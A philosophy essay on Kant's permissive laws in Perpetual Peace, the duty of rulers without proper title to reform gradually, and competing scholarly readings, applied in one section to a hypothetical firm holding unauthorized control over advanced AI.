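# Permissive laws and the duty of imperfect authorities to reform: Kant's argument and the case of an unauthorized AI steward

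## The rightful condition and the ruler who falls short of it

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the Prussian philosopher, held that people who cannot avoid dealing with one another have a duty to live under public law, and that only a republic gives public law its proper form. Few states around him were republics. In most, a monarch had inherited power that an ancestor had taken, and the people had little or no part in making the laws. Kant's political writings of the 1790s therefore discuss what rulers who fall short of the republican standard may leave as it is for a time and what they must work to change.

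The account addresses what a ruler without proper title should do. Suppose the ruler's grandfather seized the throne, but the ruler's courts still settle disputes, the constables still keep the peace, and no other body is ready to do either job. Stepping down might leave people with no law at all, while staying on and changing nothing would continue the wrong indefinitely. Kant recommended, roughly, that the ruler stay and use the power to build the constitution that people should have had from the start. He spoke of "permissive laws" of reason that let an unjust constitution stand until reform can succeed. This recommendation assumes that losing even a bad ruler is very dangerous and that having a good one is not enough.

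### Life without a common judge

Kant calls life without public authority the state of nature, by which he does not mean a period of history. In *The Science of Right*, an older English title for his *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he allows that the people in it could be as well disposed as we like to imagine. Each would still do what seemed right to them, and when two of them disagreed about a matter of right, no judge would have the standing to decide between them. He describes this condition as empty of justice, but he does not claim that everyone in it behaves unjustly.

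Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, cite a student's notes on Kant's ethics lectures for his fullest list of what the state of nature lacks: a legislator to establish what counts as right, a judge to resolve disputes impartially, and a force strong enough to make people comply. Two farmers who share a stream, for example, have no rule fixing how much water the upstream farmer may take. If they settle on a rule, such as "a fair share", they can still disagree about what it allows in a dry August, and neither has to accept the other's ruling. Even if they agree on what it allows, the downstream farmer has no assurance that the neighbour will keep to it next year. Kant held that nobody has to respect another's possessions without a guarantee of the same in return.

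Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009), an influential modern reading of Kant, treats the branches of government as cures for these defects. In Capps and Rivers's summary, a legislature replaces one-sided judgment with a decision in everyone's name, an executive supplies the assurance, and courts give definite answers in particular cases. Where all three are in place, people live in what Kant's translators call a rightful (or civil, or juridical) condition, in which public laws, courts and enforcement secure each person's freedom against everyone else's.

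### Why one party's will cannot bind the rest

The defect that matters most for the ruler without a title is the one-sided will. If the upstream farmer fences a field and announces that it is hers, everyone else supposedly acquires an obligation to keep off that they didn't have before she spoke. What entitles her to create that obligation?

Kant starts from the claim that every human being is born with a right to freedom, meaning independence from another person's compelling will, so far as it can coexist with the same freedom for all. This right includes a kind of equality: nobody has to accept obligations to others beyond those they could impose on them in return. That equality would be lost if the farmer's word alone made law for her neighbours. Only a will that binds everyone, including the farmer, can make law while preserving it, and Kant concludes that this must be a common will with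 the power to enforce its decisions. Until such a will exists, her possession of the field is only "provisional". She may defend it, but in expectation of a public settlement. Even if everyone else joined together to order her off, theirs would still be a one-sided will, with no better title than hers.

Kant reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument in *Theory and Practice* (1793). He argues that people cannot wrong themselves, so a law that all make for all wrongs nobody. A law that one person makes for others could wrong them, so a further law would be needed to limit what that person may legislate. Hence "an individual will cannot legislate for a commonwealth". This holds even if the ruler is benevolent. A government might treat its subjects as a father treats young children and decide for them what will make them happy. Kant calls this the greatest despotism one can conceive,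 because the subjects have no rights and can only rely on the ruler's kindness.

*Disagreement, Unilateral Judgment, and Kant’s Argument for Rule by Law* (2021) raises a powerful objection to this reasoning. Kantians say that someone who acts on a private judgment of right, despite disagreement, implicitly claims that the judgment has authority because it is their own. But people rarely think that way. The farmer acts on her judgment because she believes it is correct, and she would drop it if she came to believe otherwise, so it is hard to see what is arrogant about acting on it.

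I would not rest the Kantian case on arrogance.

A better reply starts from the neighbour's position. Both farmers can say "because it is right" with equal sincerity, but the one who is stronger or further upstream will get her way. The other then lives under her judgment, whatever her motives. This reply works where people disagree in good faith, but it is much weaker where they do not, because nobody needs a legislature to learn that poisoning the stream is wrong.

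### The duty to leave, and the problem of who goes first

No private party can cure these defects alone, so people have to cure them together. Kant's "postulate of public right" requires those who cannot avoid one another to leave the state of nature and enter a rightful condition. Thomas Hobbes had already argued that people must leave the state of nature, but for their own safety. Kant argues that they owe it to each other, and so may compel each other to leave. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he holds that a neighbour who stays outside all law threatens me by that fact alone, before doing anything hostile, so I may require him either to join me under shared laws or to move away.

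This explains why Kant is so protective of existing governments. Whoever tears one down risks throwing everyone back into the condition they had a duty to leave. He tells subjects to obey the existing legislative power, "be its origin what it may", and he denies them any right of revolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy* puts the underlying thought this way: any state embodies the general will better than no state does. (Whether every regime that can command obedience deserves the name of a state is a separate dispute.)

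Somebody has to found the state, and before it exists no public body can authorize the founder, so the founding act looks just as one-sided as the farmer's fence. Kant more or less admits this. He writes that separate individuals cannot produce a common will merely by each wanting one, so in practice we can "count on nothing but force" to begin with. He adds that we can scarcely expect a founder who has made a nation out of a lawless crowd to let the general will settle its constitution. The most natural way to make his position consistent is to say that the founder's force is justified by the public condition it makes possible. On that reading, the founder never acquires a personal right to rule, and one who treats the state as a possession loses that justification, which was the only one available.

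### The original contract and the republic

In the meantime, a ruler without a proper mandate should test laws against what Kant calls the original contract. This is an idea that obliges a legislator to frame laws as if the united will of a whole people could have produced them. Kant did not think any people had ever signed such a contract. In his first example, a law that makes one class of subjects a hereditary ruling class fails the test, because a whole people could not possibly agree to it. In his second, a war tax that falls proportionately on everyone passes, even if the subjects think the war unnecessary, because for all they know it might be unavoidable. The tax would fail if it exempted some landowners and burdened others of the same class.

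The test is fairly easy to pass, because a law need only be one that a people could agree to, even if they would probably refuse when asked. It guides only the legislator, so subjects who think a law fails may protest but must still obey. It applies only to a law's content, so a usurper whose decrees all passed would still be a usurper.

A full answer therefore needs a constitution as well as decent laws, and for Kant that constitution is a republic. It rests on its members' freedom as human beings, their common dependence on a single legislation, and their equality as citizens. Kant distinguishes the form of sovereignty from the form, or mode, of government, which people often confuse. The form of sovereignty depends on who holds sovereign power: one person (autocracy), some (aristocracy) or all (democracy). The form of government depends on how the state uses its power, and it is either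 republican or despotic. Government is republican if the power that makes the laws is separate from the power that executes them. General rules can protect subjects only with this separation, because otherwise the officials who apply the rules could change them case by case. Government is despotic if the same ruler makes and executes the laws, because the ruler then administers the public will as a private one.

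Kant's "republic" is thus not what he calls "democracy", which he thought necessarily despotic. By democracy he meant something like an assembly of all the citizens that both passes laws and carries them out. Such an assembly could enact a law on exile in the morning and vote in the afternoon to exile a man who objected. The decision is supposedly everyone's, but the man did not agree to it, so the "all" who decided "are not quite all", in Kant's phrase. A modern state with an elected parliament and a separate executive would escape this complaint. Kant, however, would have denied the vote to women, servants and many wage labourers.

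Kant went further and claimed, less persuasively, that the fewer the rulers, the closer a constitution comes to the possibility of a republic, so that a monarchy can reform itself gradually while a democracy would need a violent revolution. Two years later, in *The Science of Right*, he was warier, writing that autocracy is the simplest form of state but also the most dangerous to the people, because it turns so easily into despotism.

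### The first servant of the state

Kant's example of an autocrat who could govern in a republican spirit was Frederick II, king of Prussia from 1740 to 1786, who called himself "the first servant of the state". Frederick's form of sovereignty was as autocratic as any, but who holds sovereign power is a separate question from how it is exercised, so a monarch can improve the mode of government without first giving up the throne. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the monarch could do this by issuing laws in the name of the people's united will and having ministers, acting as a separate executive, enforce them. Gradual reform is possible only because of this separation. If government could become more rightful only through a change of sovereign, an autocrat could only rule despotically or abdicate.

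Still, Kant's praise is limited, since he wrote only that Frederick "at least said" it. A ruler can say such a thing without giving anything up, and even one who means it may be succeeded by someone who doesn't. Capps and Rivers note that Prussia's relatively open autocracy closed under Frederick's nephew, Frederick William II. Kant's own examples are the Roman emperors Titus and Marcus Aurelius, who ruled as well as anyone but were succeeded by Domitian and Commodus. Kant argues that this could not have happened under a good constitution, because the heirs' unfitness was known early enough and the reigning emperor had enough power to exclude them. He rejects the saying that monarchy is the best constitution if the monarch is good, because it amounts to saying that the best constitution is the best.

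Governing in a republican manner is a stage on the way to a true republic, in which the citizens act through their deputies and the law rules without depending on any particular person. A ruler who cannot establish a true republic at once must keep moving the government toward one.

### A firm that holds its power in trust

Now consider a hypothetical case without a monarch. A firm has built an AI system so far ahead of all others that the firm can block any rival from building a comparable one. The firm also sets the terms on which everyone else, including governments, may use advanced AI. No legislature, treaty or election gave it this position. The firm says it holds its power in trust for humanity, and we will assume it is sincere.

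Kant wrote about states, and it is debatable whether his conclusions apply to a firm like this one. The firm is an example of an AI steward, meaning a person, organization or AI system that has decisive control over advanced AI and claims to hold it for everyone's benefit. It is also unauthorized, in the sense that no public procedure gave it its power, whatever its motives.

The firm's terms of use differ from ordinary contracts, whatever its lawyers might say, because the firm has left customers who dislike them nowhere else to go. The rivals it blocks never signed anything. Ripstein draws from Kant a question for any social convention: by what authority does it bind people who were not party to it? The firm's terms may be fair, and everyone may be able to agree to them, but that shows only that they pass the original contract test, which a usurper can also pass. Calling the firm a trustee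 would not give it that authority either. Kant calls the monarch "the trustee of the rights of men" to make monarchs humble about an office too great for any human being, and the description gives them no title to that office.

If the firm writes the terms, decides who has broken them and cuts off access, it also governs despotically by Kant's definition, however gently it does so. It could do what Frederick professed to do by publishing its rules, binding itself to them, and handing disputes to people it cannot dismiss. That would improve the mode of government but not change the form of sovereignty, because one party would still be sovereign.

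The comparison with Frederick is weakest because his state was the public authority in Prussia, whereas the firm operates in a world that already has parliaments and courts. If those institutions can still overrule the firm, it is a powerful company that ought to obey the law. The case is hard when they cannot, and when the firm's control also holds back a danger they could not contain themselves, such as a rival's unsafe system. Giving up that control overnight could then leave people less protected than before, but keeping it leaves them all under the will of a private party.

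## What Kant's permissive laws say

Kant saw a difficulty like the firm's in the badly constituted states of his own day, and addressed it in a few short passages of *Perpetual Peace*. Scholars cite them by volume and page of the Prussian Academy's edition of his works (8:347 is volume 8, page 347). He remarks at 8:347 that putting some prohibitions into effect may be delayed, and a long footnote (8:347–348) explains how a law can permit anything. He applies the idea to unjust constitutions in the first appendix (8:372–373). Much depends on single words, some of which English translations obscure.

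### Prohibitions that can wait

Kant laid out the essay like a peace treaty. It opens with six "preliminary articles", which list what states must stop doing before lasting peace is possible. Article 1 forbids them to sign a peace while secretly reserving a cause for the next war. Article 2 forbids them to acquire one another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. Article 3 opposes standing armies, and article 4 opposes borrowing to pay for foreign quarrels. Article 5 forbids forcible interference in another state's constitution, and article 6 forbids methods of war, such as assassination and poisoning, that would make it impossible to trust the enemy afterwards.

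All six articles are prohibitions, Kant says at 8:347, but only some require immediate compliance. Articles 1, 5 and 6 are strict laws (*leges strictae*), which hold whatever the circumstances and require states to stop at once. Articles 2, 3 and 4 are wide laws (*leges latae*), which states may put off carrying out, provided they do not lose sight of the end. Kant insists that the wide laws are not exceptions to the rule of right. A state with a standing army is under the same prohibition as a state without one, and circumstances affect only when it must comply.

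Kant does not explain why he draws the line where he does. A plausible explanation is that a state can obey the strict articles simply by refraining from something, such as poisoning an enemy general, which takes no preparation. But when a state disbands a large army, the soldiers need somewhere to go, and when it gives up a province, the province needs a government. (Article 3 itself calls for armies to disappear "in time".) Article 4 fits this explanation less neatly, because a state could stop borrowing tomorrow, though it could hardly repay its existing debts that quickly. If the explanation is right, the permission to delay applies only to undoing an existing arrangement and does not allow new wrongs of the same kind.

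### The inherited state

Kant gives a worked example only for article 2. At 8:344 he argues that a state is a society of people, which only the state itself may command or dispose of. It is not a possession in the way the land under it might be. He compares it to a tree trunk with its own roots, and says that grafting it onto another state would destroy its existence as a moral person and turn it into a thing. He objects to the European dynasties' habit of enlarging their territory through family alliances, as if states could marry. He does not object to a person inheriting the right to govern a kingdom, because the state then acquires a ruler, rather than the ruler acquiring the state.

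Suppose a king has inherited a neighbouring duchy and merged it into his kingdom. He closed its courts, and his officials have run it for forty years. Article 2 requires him to give the duchy its freedom back. But if he withdraws his officials at once, the duchy will have no judges, and some local strongman may take it over before anyone has formed a government. Kant allows the king to delay in such a case, because a hasty restoration could defeat its own purpose.

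However, the king may not delay *ad calendas graecas*, "until the Greek calends". Kant borrows the phrase from the emperor Augustus. It means a date that never comes, because the calends were the first day of a Roman month and the Greek calendar had no calends. The German original, *Zum ewigen Frieden*, has the word *Nimmertag*, "never-day", beside the Latin. Jonathan Bennett's plain-English version, *Toward Perpetual Peace* (2010), has "not until hell freezes over".

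The reason for the delay also determines whose interests count. The king may wait so that the restoration will last. Losing the duchy's taxes does not justify waiting under article 2, which was never meant to spare him a loss. He also may not use the extra years to make a lasting restoration harder, for example by closing the duchy's last law school.

In the last sentence of the passage, Kant explains that the prohibition applies only to how states are acquired, not to the possession of them, which every state considered lawful at the time. Taken alone, this would let the king keep the duchy for good, since he acquired it under the old rules and the new rule only stops him from doing it again. Kant cannot mean that, because he has just said that delay must not turn into a failure to restore. The sentence makes better sense as an explanation of why the king, unlike a thief, need not give up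 what he took at once. The opinion of the time excuses how he acquired the duchy but gives him no title to it, and Kant says in the same sentence that the title is missing.

In *Kant on Permissive Law*, a close study of these passages, Brecher (2025) concludes that other states may not force the king to restore the duchy immediately and that he may resist them if they try.

### How a law can permit anything

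The long footnote begins with a doubt that Kant thought reasonable, about whether permissive laws can exist. A law, in his sense, requires or forbids an action, while a permission leaves you free either way. A permissive law would therefore have to require people to do something that nobody can be required to do. If it makes no moral difference whether I walk to church or ride, I need no law permitting me to walk.

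The contradiction disappears if the requirement and the permission concern different things. In article 2, the prohibition applies to acquiring states from now on, and the permission applies to holding, for now, a state acquired in good faith under the earlier, lawless conditions. In Bennett's version of Kant, the general idea is "You must do x, but you don't have to do x yet". The king must therefore free the duchy, and the permission affects only when he must do it.

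Kant also objects to statutes that state a flat prohibition and then list exceptions. Imagine a town that forbids anyone to draw water from the reservoir, except the hospital and the brewery. Nobody could tell from the list why the brewery is exempt, who might be exempted next, or when the exemptions end. Kant says such exceptions come from groping among cases as they arise. He wants the conditions included in the formula of the prohibition. The town could instead forbid anyone to draw more water during the drought than they need to stay alive and well. The hospital could then take what its patients need, and the brewery would have to wait. Because the same sentence forbids and permits, Kant says that a prohibition written this way is at the same time a permissive law.

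Kant thought a great deal depended on this. Laws with lists of exceptions hold only in most cases, whereas a true law should hold in all of them. He compares the formulas he wants to those of mathematics, and he regrets that scholars gave up on a prize question by a Count Windischgrätz, which called for such formulas, without solving it. He seems to have sharpened his view shortly before writing the 1795 footnote. In notes from his ethics lectures of 1793–94, which Brecher discusses, permissive laws go only with prohibitions that hold "in general", because a universal prohibition leaves no room for exceptions. By the standard of the footnote, a prohibition with its conditions built in has no exceptions, so it can be universal and still permit something.

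The rule "No unjust constitutions, except in Prussia" would give the king of Prussia a privilege. A condition built into the prohibition names no ruler, so anyone who relies on it has to show that the condition holds, and the permission ends when it no longer does.

Kant did not invent the idea that a permissive law is a kind of prohibition. Brecher traces it to Alexander Baumgarten and Gottfried Achenwall, whose textbooks Kant used in his lectures. But for them the prohibition fell on other people. A law that permits me to gather firewood is, in their account, a law that forbids you to stop me. Kant puts the permission and the prohibition on the same person, so the king who may hold the duchy for now is the very person who must not keep it. (Scholars dispute whether the permission makes his holding it rightful for the time being or merely tolerates a wrong.)

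### The moral politician and the political moralist

In the first appendix Kant turns from duchies to constitutions. His opponent is the "practical man", who concedes that morality is fine in theory but claims to know that human beings will never want what lasting peace requires. Kant replies that he can conceive of a "moral politician", who adopts only those principles of statecraft that are consistent with morality, but not of a "political moralist", who forges a morality to suit the statesman's advantage. He means that what the political moralist forges cannot be morality, since he knew that such people existed and goes on to describe how they work.

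R. Latta, who wrote the preface to the 1903 English translation of Kant's essay, rightly treats the contrast between the moral politician and the political moralist as one between duty and expediency, but the two also reason in opposite orders. The moral politician starts from what right requires and then looks for a prudent way to achieve it. The political moralist starts from a goal and adjusts the principles to fit it, which Kant calls putting the cart before the horse.

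The moral politician's principle (8:372) is that when a constitution turns out to have defects, it is a duty, above all for rulers, to consider how to correct them "as soon as possible" by the standard of natural right, even if rulers must sacrifice some of their selfish interests. The English version has "remediable" defects, but in the German Kant writes of defects that people have not been able to prevent, so he seems to be thinking of a ruler who finds the defects already there.

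Kant adds that it would be absurd to demand that rulers change every defect "immediately and impetuously". Breaking the bonds of a civil society before a better constitution is ready would offend against both prudence and morality. One can demand, however, that rulers take the necessity of the change to heart, so that they "continuously approach" the best constitution. Kant's word for "immediately", *sofort*, is the same word he used at 8:347 for the promptness that strict laws require. By denying that constitutional defects must be corrected *sofort*, he classes them with the inherited duchy as wrongs whose correction may be delayed.

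A moral politician and a political moralist can act alike at a given moment. Suppose two kings both refuse to summon an elected assembly this year. The first explains that there is no register of voters and that the judges who would settle disputed elections are his own courtiers. He orders a register and appoints judges whom he cannot dismiss. Once the register is complete and the new judges are sitting, he will no longer have this reason to refuse. The second king says that his subjects are too ignorant to govern themselves and always will be, a reason he could give every year. Kant accuses the second sort of politician, the political moralist, of making improvement impossible by pleading the weakness of human nature.

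Kant lists the maxims such politicians follow without admitting it. They seize power when the chance comes, because seizing power is easier and more elegant to justify afterward (*fac et excusa*, "act and make excuses"). If their rule drives the people to revolt, they blame the people's obstinacy. They set their rivals against one another and rule them all.

Kant judges reformers who push good measures through too fast less harshly than politicians who present injustice as realism. He says these reformers, whom he calls "despotizing moralists", offend against prudence, but he expects experience to bring them gradually onto a better course. He does not expect this of the politicians, because they have given up the aim of reform. This ranking is surprising because Kant also thought that haste could destroy the legal order, and a society that has collapsed may not get the chance to learn from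 it. Presumably he had smaller errors in mind. Even so, it would be a mistake to read the permission to delay as a general preference for caution.

### Ripe for change

In the footnote at 8:373, Kant speaks of "permissive laws of reason" that cover constitutions. They allow public law tainted with injustice to stand until everything has either ripened of itself for a complete change or come close to ripeness by peaceful means. He argues that a legal constitution, even one that conforms to right only to a small degree, is better than none, and that premature reform would leave none.

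Kant argues that people have a duty to live under public law. A bad constitution, if it is a legal one at all, keeps them under public law, and a hasty reform would leave them without any. So the ruler may leave the bad constitution standing until reform no longer carries that danger. The argument depends on a broad empirical premise, since Kant writes as if hasty reform always ended in anarchy. Brecher thinks Kant probably had in mind the reforms that Joseph II rushed through in Austria, but that example doesn't clearly support the premise. Joseph withdrew most of his Hungarian reforms in 1790, a few weeks before he died, and in Hungary, at least, the legal order survived.

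The example brings out a difference between the two passages. At 8:347 a ruler may delay if haste would defeat the purpose. In the footnote at 8:373 a ruler may delay because haste would leave people with no law. The first reason is much wider, since almost any reform might fail, and a ruler who could wait whenever failure was possible could wait forever. Where constitutions are concerned, the narrower reason is the safer one to hold rulers to, and it is the one Kant actually gives for them. (He separately allows a ruler to postpone reform while other states threaten to swallow the country.)

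Even the narrower reason, that a bad legal constitution is "better than none", applies only when the choice is between bad law and no law. It does not support a ruler who keeps a bad constitution when another legal order is ready to take over, with courts that people will obey and constables to enforce their judgments. It also does not support a ruler whose soldiers take what they like, because there is then no legal constitution to preserve.

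Kant's two routes to ripeness differ slightly in how ripe things must be before the change. The English version says that "this maturity" may be brought about by peaceful means, which suggests that full ripeness is required either way. In the German, Kant requires only that peaceful means have brought things *near* to ripeness (*der Reife nahe gebracht*). A ruler who has been preparing the change would then have to make it before everything was perfect. This reading depends on a single adverb, which Kant may have chosen loosely, but the idea is sensible. People learn to run elections partly by running them, so some of the ripening can happen only after the change.

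In the main text, Kant partly explains what has to ripen. He says that a people gradually becomes receptive to the mere idea of the law's authority, as if the law had physical force. For example, a man pays his fine because a court has ordered it, even though no constable is at the door. In this way the people "is found fit" to make its own laws, though Kant does not say who judges whether it is fit.

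The ruler has a duty to reform even during the unripe period, so the phrase "of itself" does not permit him to sit and wait. In the next sentence of the footnote, Kant says that political wisdom will make reform a duty, and the German adds that this holds "in the state in which things now are", words that the English version drops. What the ruler may postpone is a complete overturning of the constitution (*völlige Umwälzung*). A king who cannot yet hand lawmaking to an assembly may well be able to stop judging cases himself, and nothing in the footnote permits him to delay that.

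If a revolution, however unlawful, has produced a more lawful constitution, nobody is permitted to lead the people back to the old one, although Kant also thinks that those who took part deserved punishment as rebels while the revolution lasted. Wise rulers, in his view, will treat revolutions as a call for thorough reform, not as an excuse for still greater oppression. Kant's concern is to protect the existence of a legal order, and this gives the old ruler no special claim.

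### The permission in one sentence

Kant wanted the conditions of a permission written into the prohibition, though he never wrote out such a formula for constitutions. It might read: no ruler may keep an unjust constitution in force for longer than it takes, with steady effort, to replace it without a collapse into lawlessness. This combines a standing prohibition, a reason for delay, a limit set by that reason, and a continuing duty.

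The prohibition remains in force throughout. A ruler who relies on the permission has shown only that it is too early to replace the constitution, not that the constitution is just. According to Brecher, the prohibition itself limits the permission, so a ruler may postpone the change only to the extent that, and for as long as, the change would be impossible without the delay.

If the reason for delay is the danger of collapse, then delay is justified only while it makes collapse less likely. Once the duchy has its own judges and an army that answers to its own government, the king's officials should leave, even if nobody has asked them to and even if they govern rather well.

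Without the continuing duty, a ruler could prolong the reason for delay by neglect. The king could train no judges and plead every year that there were none. The phrase "with steady effort" rules this out by limiting the permitted delay to the time the change would take a ruler who was trying. If a diligent king could have had the courts running in five years and an idle one has let fifteen pass, the last ten were not a permitted delay. Kant does not say whether the idle king loses the permission altogether, but it would still be wrong to abolish the constitution in a day, because his idleness would not make anarchy any less bad.

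### A pace without a date

Kant says a good deal about how fast a ruler must reform. The relevant expressions follow, with his original German from 1795.

| Kant's words | Where they stand | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| *so fort*, "at once" | 8:347, on strict laws | Stop now, whatever the circumstances |
| *nicht auf den Nimmertag*, "not until never-day" | 8:347, on article 2 | The delay must come to an end |
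| *sobald wie möglich*, "as soon as possible" | 8:372, on defects in a constitution | Take the earliest feasible time |
| *in beständiger Annäherung*, "in constant approach" | 8:372, on those in power | Do not stand still |
| *so lange … bis*, "so long … until" | 8:373, footnote | The delay ends at ripeness, or near it |
| *in dem Zustande, worin die Dinge jetzt sind*, "in the state in which things now are" | 8:373, footnote | Begin reforming already |
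| *unabläßig zu nähern*, "to approach unceasingly" | Later in the first appendix | Keep moving as circumstances allow |

None of these limits sets a date or a number of years. Each depends on an event or on the ruler's effort, much as a plaster cast stays on until the bone has healed. The permission therefore never forces a ruler to act when acting would be disastrous. But somebody has to decide whether the time has come, and a ruler who likes being in charge can always claim that it hasn't.

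Some of these expressions are weak on their own. A king who gives up half of his remaining powers every ten years constantly approaches a republic but never reaches one. After fifty years he still has one thirty-second of the powers he started with. When Kant writes at the end of the essay that we may be able to realize public right only by approaching it without end, he is discussing peace among all the states of the world, and he hopes that equal steps forward will take less and less time. For a single constitution, he speaks of a complete change. In any case, "as soon as possible" would rule out the king's schedule if he could safely go faster.

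Kant sets no date for reform, and this leaves a harder problem that comes from his own account of what rulers can know. He says that the moral politician's task is clear to everyone, while the political moralist's calculations require a great deal of knowledge about how people behave and remain uncertain even then. But judging whether a particular country can change its constitution this year without collapsing requires the same kind of uncertain calculation. A ruler can therefore be sure which direction reform should take while being honestly unsure when to carry it out. Nothing in these passages, however, prevents a ruler from setting a date.

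## Whether the permission tolerates a wrong or removes it

Suppose the king who inherited the duchy reopens the law school and begins to train judges. With steady work, the duchy could have its own courts in five years. In the third year, one of his officials decides a dispute over water rights, and a miller loses his mill. The official is honest, but he applies a royal decree that nobody in the duchy had any part in making, and the miller has no court of his own country to turn to. Then the king neglects this work. In the eighth year, another official applies the same decree, and a weaver loses her workshop.

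The weaver has a complaint against the king, because by then the king's permission to delay has run out. Kant's interpreters disagree about the miller. Some hold that the king wrongs the miller too, and that the permissive law only lets him continue for a time. Others hold that the king wrongs nobody by waiting while he is permitted to wait. The answer affects what a ruler owes to the people who lived under the old constitution while the new one was being prepared.

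### A law of exception

The view that the king wrongs the miller goes back to Reinhard Brandt, whose 1982 essay on permissive law framed the later discussion. Brecher reports Brandt as holding that a permissive law provisionally allows something that remains forbidden in itself. On this view, the ruler may use force where right is still missing, and in some sense against right, and others may not press their rightful claims against him. Brandt thinks Kant needed such a law because without it nobody could create legal institutions. Vujeva's *Kant's Idea of the Permissive Law* calls this "the law of exception". Katrin Flikschuh follows Brandt in *Kant and Modern Political Philosophy* (2000), and both apply the idea to Kant's theory of property. Christoph Horn says more starkly that the ruler violates the law that protects everyone's outer freedom, but does so with "the idea of right on his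 side".

Much of Kant's wording supports the toleration reading. His footnote on constitutions speaks of public law tainted with injustice, and he never suggests that the taint disappears when the ruler has a good reason to wait. He also denies that the king has a title to the inherited duchy, and he adds that if someone acquired a state in this way after a civil condition existed, the possession would have to cease, "as a wrong", as soon as anyone discovered the defect. The defect is apparently the same before and after a civil condition exists, and only the response to it changes, as we would expect if Kant were tolerating it. In student notes from his lectures of 1793–94, he speaks of a law that lets might hold for right. The toleration reading also gives weight to the miller's position, since he lives under a law that other people made for him, however excellent the king's reasons are.

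Against this, Jacob Weinrib's *Permissive Laws and the Dynamism of Kantian Justice* (2014) cites Kant's rule in *The Science of Right* that we must wrong no one, even if the only way to avoid it is to give up all dealings with other people. If right is that strict, a ruler cannot justify a few years of wrongs by the better constitution they lead to.

Brandt's defenders could reply that a king cannot shun society, given the duty to live under public law. He would leave his subjects without public law by walking away and wrong the miller by staying, so perhaps he does wrong either way. But Kant rules out this reply, because he holds that duties cannot conflict. Only their grounds can, and then the stronger ground prevails. If the need to keep people under law is the stronger ground, the king has no duty to free the duchy today, and it is hard to say what prohibition he breaks by waiting.

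Kant also had a separate category for wrongs that go unpunished. In his example, a shipwrecked man pushes another off a plank to save himself. No penal law could deter him, since the threat of execution later cannot outweigh the certainty of drowning now. Kant concludes that courts cannot punish the man, but that the deed is still wrong, and that lawyers who speak of a "right of necessity" confuse being unpunishable with being right. He doesn't use permissive laws to explain the case, so when he does speak of a permissive law, he probably means more than leaving a wrong unpunished.

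### Ypi's two moments

Lea Ypi's *A Permissive Theory of Territorial Rights* (2010) gives the most careful version of the toleration reading. It begins with an environmental group whose members have agreed never to fly. They are invited to a meeting that may decide on measures to reduce air travel, and they can reach it only by plane. At this point, which Ypi calls T1, a permissive principle suspends their rule, because breaking it will help bring about a world in which people keep it. If the meeting succeeds, there may be other ways to travel by a later time, T2, and the permission then ends. The permission is conditional, because the flight must serve the rule's purpose, and provisional, because it lasts only until people have achieved that purpose.

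Ypi applies the idea to national borders. States got their territory through wars, expulsions and dynastic bargains, and each keeps out people who never agreed to its borders. In Ypi's view, citizens may hold their territory if and only if they are politically committed to a global authority that would settle such claims in the name of all. Until that authority exists, "others are being wronged regardless of the agent's intentions", and the wrong requires redress even if the state does not recognize it.

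On this view, T1 lasts as long as the duchy has no judges, and T2 comes when it has them. The king may keep the duchy until T2, but the miller still has a claim. Ypi limits the permission to what a state has already taken. It does not allow a new seizure, even one meant to force a reluctant neighbour into a just union. Kant likewise held that European colonists who claimed to be bringing law to peoples without states could not justify their unjust means by their good intentions. So the king may not annex a second duchy, even if he plans to release it later in better condition.

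The flight example fits this restriction poorly. The flight is a new act, taken for a future benefit, so if permissive principles apply only retrospectively, the campaigners should stay at home. The campaigners also made their rule for themselves and can suspend it without taking away anything another person could claim, whereas the king cannot waive the miller's rights in that way.

Ypi takes Kant's phrase about "necessitation" to an act to which nobody can be necessitated as his definition of a permissive law, but in the footnote Kant uses those words for the apparent contradiction that he goes on to remove. The phrase therefore does not support the idea that a law can permit what it continues to forbid. Alice Pinheiro Walla, in her chapter in *Law and Morality in Kant*, adds that allowing something contrary to right for the sake of right sounds strikingly consequentialist, as if good enough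 results could justify the act, which would be a surprising view for Kant to hold.

### A prohibition that does not reach the act

Brecher's reading avoids these problems by denying that the king does anything forbidden. Because Kant wants the conditions of a permission written into the prohibition, the two belong to a single law. Brecher argues that a single law could not both forbid an act and tolerate violations of itself. Kant calls his permissive laws principles of reason, and reason cannot contradict itself in this way. Where the conditions hold, the prohibition does not apply to the delay, so the delay is permissible and not merely tolerated. Kant makes the same point when he denies that his wide laws make exceptions to the rule of right.

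Everyday rules often work like this. Suppose a hospital forbids anyone to be on a ward without a mask. A visitor wearing a mask breaks no rule, so the nurses have no violation to tolerate. If he takes the mask off inside, he breaks the rule from that moment, even though he entered properly.

Brecher concedes that the phrase public law "tainted with injustice" looks like toleration, but points out that Kant allows the ruler to defer certain changes, and only so far as the injustice cannot be remedied without the deferral. The constitution can remain unjust while the ruler does no wrong by keeping it for now. Suppose a woman inherits a house whose garden wall stands on the neighbour's land and holds up the hillside. If she pulls it down before building another support, the hill will bury the neighbour's kitchen. The wall is still on the wrong side of the boundary, but she does nothing wrong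 by leaving it there until the new support is ready.

Kant's account of parents gives Brecher another parallel. Kant derives their power over their children from a permissive law. Parents may fetch a child back from a stranger almost as if they were recovering property, but they may use this power only to maintain, raise and educate the child. They may not sell or injure the child, and their right ends by itself when the child comes of age. Nobody would describe good parents as committing a tolerated offence against their children for eighteen years. They brought a person into the world without asking, so they have a duty of care, and the power exists because of that duty. (The parallel is only in the structure of the permission, since Kant rejected paternal government.)

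The licence reading is the better interpretation of the 1795 text. Its main difficulty is the miller's case. For him, the third year is no different from the eighth, since both have the same decree and no court. Yet if Brecher is right, the weaver can complain about the delay and the miller cannot, and the difference depends on how hard the king was working in his distant capital. That seems odd if rights exist to protect the people who hold them.

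Some complaints depend on facts of this kind. A creditor whose debtor has until June to pay cannot complain in May, however badly she needs the money. But she agreed to that date, whereas nobody in the duchy agreed to wait five years. The king's claim depends entirely on the conditions that make the delay permissible. A ruler who misjudges those conditions is slow to correct a wrong and also mistakenly believes he is not committing one.

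### The apple on the wall

Joachim Hruschka accepts something like Brandt's reading for *Perpetual Peace* but thinks Kant had changed his mind by 1797. According to Hruschka, a permissive law in *The Science of Right* gives a legal effect to acts that were neither required nor forbidden, and has nothing to do with prohibited acts.

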